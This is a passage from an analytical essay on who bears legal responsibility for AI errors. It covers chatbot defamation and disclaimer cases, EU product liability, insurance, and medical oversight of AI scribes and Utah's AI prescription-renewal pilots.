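Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Such a term can bind only people who accepted it. Walters did not agree to anything by being the subject of Riehl's question, and the same is true of Wolf River Electric. In a defamation case, a warning instead works by changing how readers understand the statement.

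| Claim | Does the victim have to prove carelessness? | What a warning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (Moffatt) | Yes | Make it unreasonable to rely on the answer |
| American defamation (Walters) | Yes | Show that readers didn't take the statement as fact, and that the developer took care |
| German order to stop (Munich) | No | Very little, if the statement makes sense on its own |
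| Negligence in China (Hangzhou) | Yes | Help to show that the provider took care |

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes OpenAI's win to both the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output. It is unclear whether the disclaimers alone would have been enough. Goldman observes that if they are enough, there is no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit, because every chatbot has them.

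The Munich judges rejected a similar argument from Google, whose lawyers said that users know they can't blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The court answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't excuse whoever made it. German law already treats newspapers this way. Because many people read only the front page, a headline that is complete in itself has to be true even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the summaries would lose much of their value if everybody had to check every link. This is a good objection to most general disclaimers, since a company that promotes a tool because it saves people the trouble of looking things up can't also expect them to look everything up.

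General warnings also waste effort. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer about refunds. If each customer spends ten minutes checking it, they spend about 167 hours in total finding a mistake that one employee could have corrected in an afternoon. The airline is therefore the cheapest cost avoider.

A warning is a better reason to shift responsibility to the user when it specifies which answer to doubt and how to check it, as in "I couldn't find this year's fee, so please call the office before you pay." A notice at the bottom of every page that "AI can make mistakes" does neither. The case for shifting responsibility is also stronger if the user is an expert who can easily check the answer, as Riehl was.

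Tedone expects disclaimers to become less effective as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more, because courts will find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts the output. The "accuracy paradox" that Li and colleagues describe suggests the same. If they are right, a developer that cuts its error rate would face fewer claims but have a weaker defence against each one.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

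The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it online. It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

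The directive also makes defects easier to prove. National Law Review points out that often nobody understands why a generative AI system behaved as it did in enough detail for traditional defect analysis. European courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They will also be able to presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

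However, the directive covers only some kinds of harm:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

The directive would not have helped any of the people and companies described so far. Moffatt lost money, Wolf River Electric says it lost contracts, and the others complained mainly of damage to their reputations. The directive would matter more to someone who takes a dangerous dose of a medicine because of a chatbot's answer.

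Even that person would face an obstacle, because EU law may not treat a chatbot's answer as a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive likewise states that information is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The victim could reply that the software's function is to produce answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. The victim's argument seems stronger to me for software sold to give health advice, but no court has settled the question.

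A known and disclosed error rate can probably be a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A label that reads "2% of doses may be wrong" is therefore not a complete defence. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but disclosure may even remove that defence, since a company can hardly make this claim about an error rate it published.

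A product doesn't have to be perfect, so an error rate above zero isn't automatically a defect. A court will probably need something to compare the rate with. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that when a series of pacemakers had an abnormally high risk of failure, every device in the series could count as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. By analogy, a dosing tool that errs once in 1,000 answers might be defective if similar tools err once in 100,000. If all of them err once in 1,000, the victim would have to argue that nobody should have sold such a tool for choosing doses.

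In the EU, national law still largely governs claims for financial loss and damage to reputation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to win by giving victims access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European with a claim like Moffatt's therefore depends on the contract and negligence law of whichever country's rules apply.

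In the United States, victims are testing whether existing product liability law covers chatbots. National Law Review describes a group of suits against OpenAI that California courts are handling together, and a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT enabled a murder-suicide. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. In suits over how a company described its product's safety, courts could examine its marketing as well as its disclaimers.

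### Who pays for errors that reasonable care can't prevent

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year. After all reasonable precautions, 0.5% of the answers are wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer €100. The total loss is €50,000 a year, or 50 cents per answer. Customers bear this loss under fault-based liability, and the shop bears it under strict liability.

In theory, strict liability and negligence can lead a shop to take the same precautions against its chatbot's errors. Under strict liability, the shop pays for every error, so it will take any precaution that costs less than the errors it prevents. Under negligence, the shop pays only when it is careless, but it will take the same precautions if the court defines carelessness by the Hand formula, which compares the same two costs.

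The rules differ in how much they encourage companies to use chatbots, a point the legal economist Steven Shavell made about accidents in general in 1980. Suppose that the chatbot saves the shop 30 cents per answer compared with staff, and that staff never make mistakes. Under fault-based liability, the shop gains €30,000 a year from the chatbot while its customers lose €50,000. Under strict liability, the chatbot would leave the shop €20,000 worse off, so the shop would keep its staff. Or it might find that half the questions cause 90% of the losses and pass those to staff. The chatbot would then save €15,000 and cause €5,000 in losses, so the shop could compensate its customers in full and still gain €10,000. Strict liability therefore gives the shop a reason to find out which questions its chatbot should not answer, without a regulator having to set a threshold.

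Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never hear about, such as an extra month of testing, and it spares victims the cost of proving what reasonable care would have been. Walters failed to prove that, and hiring an expert witness to prove it would not be worthwhile in a claim for C$650.

The best argument for fault-based liability is that developers don't receive most of the benefit from their models. Under strict liability, if a free chatbot helps a million people and harms ten, the developer has to compensate the ten but can't charge the million. It might then make the model refuse far too often. The easiest way to avoid strict liability for defamation is to say nothing critical about anyone, but that would also deprive people of true information about crooked companies. Customers might also check the model's answers less if they knew that someone else would pay for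 mistakes, though courts can reduce the award to someone who ignored an obvious one.

How well these arguments apply depends on the defendant. An airline's chatbot that explains the airline's own refund policy is close to an ideal case for strict liability. The airline knows the policy, can correct the chatbot's answer, chose to replace its staff with the chatbot, and already charges the customers it would have to compensate. None of this is true of the developer of a general-purpose model when a user asks about a stranger. Fault-based liability suits that developer better, provided that failing to act on a specific complaint counts as fault. Victims who cannot prove fault should still be able to get an order to stop the false statements, as in Munich, because such an order costs the developer little compared with damages.

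### Contracts and insurance

Businesses that buy AI-assisted work can settle these questions in advance. A refund is one common remedy. In 2025 Deloitte, the consulting firm, delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system behind its welfare penalties, under a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic found that the report cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment. The government accepted that the recommendations still stood.

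A partial refund treats invented sources as a defect in quality, much as NeurIPS did with its papers, rather than as proof that the work is worthless. It returns some of the price but doesn't cover any harm the report may have caused. A customer who cares more about sources could write a stricter tolerance into the contract. For example, the contract could let the customer check 50 random references on delivery and reject the report if any doesn't exist. If 5% of the references were invented, this test would catch the problem 92% of the time. If 1% were invented, it would catch the problem only 39% of the time, so a customer who wanted a rate near zero would have to check every reference.

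Some insurance policies state a numerical tolerance for errors. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The insurer first measures how well the system works. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when the policy began and then fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold a similar guarantee since 2018.

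Under such a policy, the deployer bears any losses from the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start. The policy would have covered Air Canada for the wrong answer Moffatt received only if the chatbot as a whole had become less accurate than the insurer expected. The policy is still useful because it makes someone measure the error rate before launch and gives the insurer a reason to monitor it afterwards. The deployer and the insurer also have to agree on which questions to test and who grades the answers.

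Other insurers are moving to exclude AI from their coverage instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that covers almost any use of AI. Insurers' interest in such exclusions was still growing in July, according to Claims Journal.

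Insurers have good reason to be nervous because many of their customers may use the same model. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a given year, and the claims are independent, it will pay about €10 million a year on average, and its total will exceed €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use one model and its failures hit them together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The average annual cost is still €10 million, but few insurers could survive a €1 billion loss in one year.

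Insurance exclusions can leave victims without compensation that the law entitles them to. A small clinic whose policy doesn't cover its chatbot may lose in court and be unable to pay. Lawmakers who choose strict liability for deployers may therefore have to require insurance too, as most countries do for drivers. Insurers will then want to know each system's error rate before they set a price.

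## Medical standards for AI errors

In medicine, the company that makes an AI tool, the hospital that installs it and the clinician who uses it share responsibility for its errors. Regulators accept that these tools will make mistakes and grade each one by how badly and how often it could hurt a patient.

### Risk management under ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer lists the ways its device could hurt someone and estimates the severity and probability of each harm. It then reduces the risks, relying on warnings only as a last resort. If a risk is still too high and the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, the medical benefit must outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting reports after the device goes on sale.

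The standard sets no maximum probability of harm. It leaves the manufacturer to choose the criteria for acceptable risk, as does Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded appointments, for 200,000 notes a year. With invented figures, the estimates for two kinds of error might look like this:

| Error | Drafts affected in a year | Signed uncorrected | Patients harmed | Typical harm |
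|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong appointment time | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | A missed visit |
| Wrong drug allergy | 20 | 10 | 0.2 | A severe reaction |

The scribe gets appointment times wrong 50 times as often as allergies. The hospital should still fix the allergy errors first if it thinks one severe reaction every five years is worse than 250 missed visits. It could do this by copying the allergy list straight from the patient's record so the AI can't rewrite it. That would remove the most dangerous error but cut the total number of errors by only 2%, so a hospital that tracked a single hallucination rate would hardly notice the improvement.

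### Which software the FDA regulates

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) set out the four conditions. To qualify, the software must be intended to:

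- leave medical images and signals from diagnostic devices alone
- display, analyse or print medical information
- support or advise a health professional, as opposed to a patient
- let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An AI that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device. A tool that suggests drug doses to doctors could meet all four and be sold without FDA review.

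The fourth condition relies on the clinician to catch errors. If a tool recommends a lower dose of a blood thinner and shows the kidney test behind the advice, a doctor can notice that the test is two years old. If the tool shows only the dose, the doctor can't catch that mistake, and someone else has to make sure the tool is reliable. Developers who want to stay outside device regulation therefore need to show the relevant facts about the patient and what information the software lacks, as National Law Review explains.

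The FDA loosened its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued on 6 January 2026. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. On 7 January, the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports.

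The fourth condition is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, while patients depend on what doctors actually do with it. Doctors in the planted-error experiments were free to check the AI's work and still missed many of its mistakes. Doctors may also scrutinize a single recommendation less than a list, because they have to compare the options on a list to choose one. Language models can also write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they arrived at the advice. A link to the guideline and the test result gives the doctor something to check. The FDA could strengthen the condition by asking developers to plant errors in the advice and measure how many of them clinicians catch.

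### Who answers for an AI-drafted note

American vendors generally sell AI scribes as documentation tools, without FDA review. The clinician edits and signs the draft, which then enters the patient's record under the clinician's name. Vendors' contracts commonly require this review and disclaim responsibility for errors it misses, but their advertising can play down the clinician's role. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, as advertising that its software drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

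The hospital's main job is to look for patterns that no single clinician could see. Suppose a software update makes a scribe drop the word "no" from one note in 500. A doctor who signs 400 notes a month would see the error less than once a month and probably take it for a slip. A hospital with 200 such doctors would have 160 of these errors a month. A monthly audit of a few hundred notes might reveal only one of them, but a reporting button that sends every correction to one office could reveal dozens.

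Official guidance assigns these jobs without saying how many errors are too many:

- NHS England's guidance of April 2025 on AI scribes treats products that summarise conversations as likely medical devices. It expects both the supplier and the organisation using the product to document the clinical risks, and warns that the organisation may still be liable for errors. Clinicians must review what the product writes.
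- The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It asks hospitals to set up AI governance, monitor quality, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary.
- The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in April 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. They should be ready to explain why they followed its advice or departed from it.

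None of the three sets a maximum hallucination rate. One good reason is that the same rate could be harmless in a skin clinic and dangerous in intensive care. Another is that hospitals don't yet measure errors in the same way. Croxford and colleagues found that many published methods for grading medical text can't be checked for validity because researchers reported too little about how they developed them.

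Without a national limit on errors, each hospital has to decide for itself how many to tolerate. A large hospital can hire people to audit its AI scribe, while a clinic with three doctors will probably accept whatever error rate the vendor supplies. A standard way to report errors would help small clinics more than a national limit would, since they could at least compare products.

### The Pieces settlement

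The best-known dispute over a vendor's figure ended in September 2024, when Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major hospitals in the state were using its software. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

Paxton's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate. According to Pieces, it also cost the company no money, although the law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024)).

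Pieces instead agreed to clearly disclose how it defines the measure behind any accuracy figure it advertises, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports. Kelley Drye adds that it can have an independent auditor substantiate the figure rather than make this disclosure. Pieces must also make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on its products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one.

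The settlement describes a hallucination broadly, as output that is "incorrect or misleading", so the advertised rate depended mostly on how "severe" was defined. In the trial of AI-drafted notes mentioned earlier, 11.5% of notes contained a hallucination. If Pieces' notes contained them as often, the advertised rate would mean that fewer than one in 11,500 of the notes with a hallucination had a severe one. That would be possible under a narrow enough definition, such as an error that would probably kill the patient, but a hospital might reasonably have assumed a broader one.

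The denominator matters just as much. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 severe hallucinations if it were measured per summary, but 2,160 if it were measured per statement and each summary had 40 statements.

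Proving a rate this low also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or about 12 years for one person working full time. The reviewers would also have to notice every severe error they came across. A hospital shown an error rate this low should first ask how many summaries people checked.

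Texas did not set a maximum error rate for Pieces' software. A state can let hospitals decide how many errors to accept and still require vendors to give them figures they can interpret.

### When a doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. If an AI gave the doctor wrong advice, the AI's mistake doesn't prove that the doctor was careless. A court has to consider what a competent doctor would have done with the same advice.

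| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | No injury from the advice | Liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error |
| Doctor rejected the advice | Liable if a competent doctor would have accepted it | No injury from the advice |

The experiments on human checking reveal a problem for patients. If most competent doctors would miss a particular error, a doctor who misses it has probably met the standard of care, so the patient probably can't recover damages from the doctor. The patient could argue that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring the tool, or that the vendor sold a defective product. To prove either, the patient would probably need test results and records that only the hospital and the vendor have.

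The rules also give doctors a reason to agree with the AI. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, members of the public judged imaginary cases. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors faced less risk of liability if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment gave them no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people were more likely to side with a patient whose abnormality a radiologist had missed if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist. Hospitals that publish their tools' error rates may therefore protect their doctors, because jurors can see why a sensible person might have doubted the AI.

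Courts have said little so far about doctors who rely on language models, but legislators have started to specify who must check the output. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis only if they review the records it creates, though it sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. The law also requires practitioners to tell patients that they use AI.

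The standard of care will probably shift as the tools improve. American courts usually measure a doctor against what other doctors do, so ignoring a tool that few colleagues use isn't negligent, but it becomes harder to defend once most of them use it. Courts can also require more than the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors hadn't tested a patient under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease affected only about one person in 25,000 at that age. Washington's Supreme Court held them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. Few courts have followed the decision, but its reasoning would suit an AI that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations at almost no cost, if its false alarms take up little of the doctor's time.

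Better tools could also reduce how much checking the law requires. If a scribe made one serious error in 10,000 notes, a court might accept that a reasonable doctor reads the medicines and the plan closely and skims the rest. Doctors might then face liability for refusing to use the scribe but not for missing its rare mistakes, so injured patients would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the vendor.

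### Prescription renewals without a doctor

Utah is testing what happens when no clinician reviews a decision before it takes effect. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules for a company for a limited time while it tests a product. Since January 2026, Doctronic, an AI health company, has offered residents renewals of about 190 medicines for $4 each. The process follows a plan attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October:

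1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health.
4. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor.

The software can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

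A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Its software must refer the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Both agreements reduce human review in stages, but only Legion's has pass marks, according to a fact sheet by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Stage | Review | Doctronic's pass mark | Legion's pass mark |
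|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | A doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | None stated | More than 98% agreement |
| Next 1,000 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards | None stated | More than 99% agreement |
| After that | Monthly samples (5–10% for Doctronic) | None stated | None stated |

Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. These limits are less strict than they look because the samples are small. Four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a long-run rate of 4%, and nine in 1,000 with about 1.7%.

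An AI can also agree with a doctor and still be wrong, because doctors disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the company's results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed ones, and counting every renewal that either doctor approved raised the figure to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. Neither figure would have met Legion's first pass mark.

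The AI passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could also let through more bad renewals, and agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply. A company that adjusts its software this way should have to repeat at least part of the first stage.

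Later figures raise more doubts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that reporters obtained from the state, covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Among the renewals that doctors reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. That would be about 2% if doctors reviewed 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. The company has said there were no adverse events, but a few hundred renewals are enough to rule out only fairly common ones, and users may not report problems to the app.

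The amount of review in the second stage is also unclear. The agreement requires doctors to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10%. If 1% of renewals were unsafe, a full review would include about ten unsafe renewals and a 10% sample about one.

### What the software can't see

Doctors object most strongly that the software may lack the data to recognise a risky renewal. An article in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted in Nonalgorithmic, states that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For example, a pharmacy record shows what the patient collected, but not whether their kidneys have since begun to fail.

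Utah's AI office argued in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that requiring full medical records would hold AI to a standard that several existing services don't meet. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve prescription renewals with little review, and pharmacists in most states can supply emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office also cited estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, without requiring either.

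The comparison is fair to a point. Its main weakness, which the office noted, is that a pharmacist who gives an emergency refill often knows the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Old test results mislead most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic handles. The 125,000 deaths have many causes, so they don't measure how many lives quicker renewals would save.

The office relied heavily on having excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes two drugs that need blood tests, the thyroid medicine levothyroxine and a heart failure drug. The memorandum itself proposed stricter rules for several drugs on the list. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For two common blood thinners and a related drug, it would require a 30-day first supply, questions about bleeding before each refill, recent laboratory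 results and a doctor's visit at about day 90. These rules are closer to ISO 14971 than a single agreement rate is, because they add safeguards where an error would do the most harm.

Responsibility is harder to trace than in an ordinary renewal, where one doctor can lose a licence. Under the agreement, state regulators won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. Patients keep their legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But the memorandum found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the first clause removed and the limit lifted for renewals. Nearly four months later, the JAMA Internal Medicine article still described terms that capped damages and required patients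 to use private arbitration. A state that takes the doctor out of the decision should settle who is liable before the first renewal, since only the company then controls the error rate.

The federal position is unsettled too. In its final stage, Doctronic's software acts without a clinician reviewing the basis for each decision, so it seems to fall outside the FDA's exemption for decision support. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)).

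The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it took effect. In April the board urged the state to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The state continued the pilot and formed a joint working group with the board. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. It also pointed to limited evidence before the launch and a need for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

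Utah has since responded to some of this criticism. Its latest medical pilots, announced in October, have outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One pilot lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Other states have banned some uses entirely. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy.

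### Graded errors and fabricated citations

When Doctronic's AI and its doctors disagreed in the first few months, the company graded each disagreement from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Judges may likewise reduce a lawyer's penalty for citing an invented case if it did little damage, but they don't regard any number of invented cases as acceptable.

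Medical and legal standards for AI errors differ partly because doing without the AI can cause more harm in medicine. A patient who can't renew a blood pressure medicine may have a stroke, so a regulator has to weigh the software's errors against the harm from missed doses. Deleting a citation that nobody can find does very little harm to a legal brief.

The difficulty of checking also matters. A quick lookup can verify a citation, but confirming that a medicine is still right for a patient may take a blood test, an examination and a judgement on which good doctors can disagree. If no errors were allowed, nobody could renew the prescription, with or without AI.

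Courts and medical regulators also protect different things. A lawyer's signature is a promise to the court, and citing an invented case breaks that promise even if the client would have won anyway. A device regulator approves a product for thousands of patients before any of them has used it, so it can only judge the product by its error rates. Once something has gone wrong for a particular patient, the medical standard becomes more like the court's. A malpractice jury asks whether the doctor took proper care in that case, and it would give little weight to the doctor's 9,999 other notes that were correct.

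Medicine and law differ less in how they treat errors of the same kind. Hospitals treat a few mistakes, such as operating on the wrong side of the body, as "never events" because simple checks should prevent them. Utah doesn't let AI renew prescriptions for controlled drugs at all. Courts are more forgiving when a lawyer misreads a real case than when a lawyer cites an invented one, and misreading a case is the legal mistake most like a debatable renewal.

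An allergy invented by an AI scribe is much like a fabricated citation. Software can compare the note with the patient's existing record in seconds and flag any difference for the doctor. A hospital with access to this check should tolerate almost no invented allergies in signed notes, even if it accepts many clumsy sentences and a fair number of wrong appointment times.
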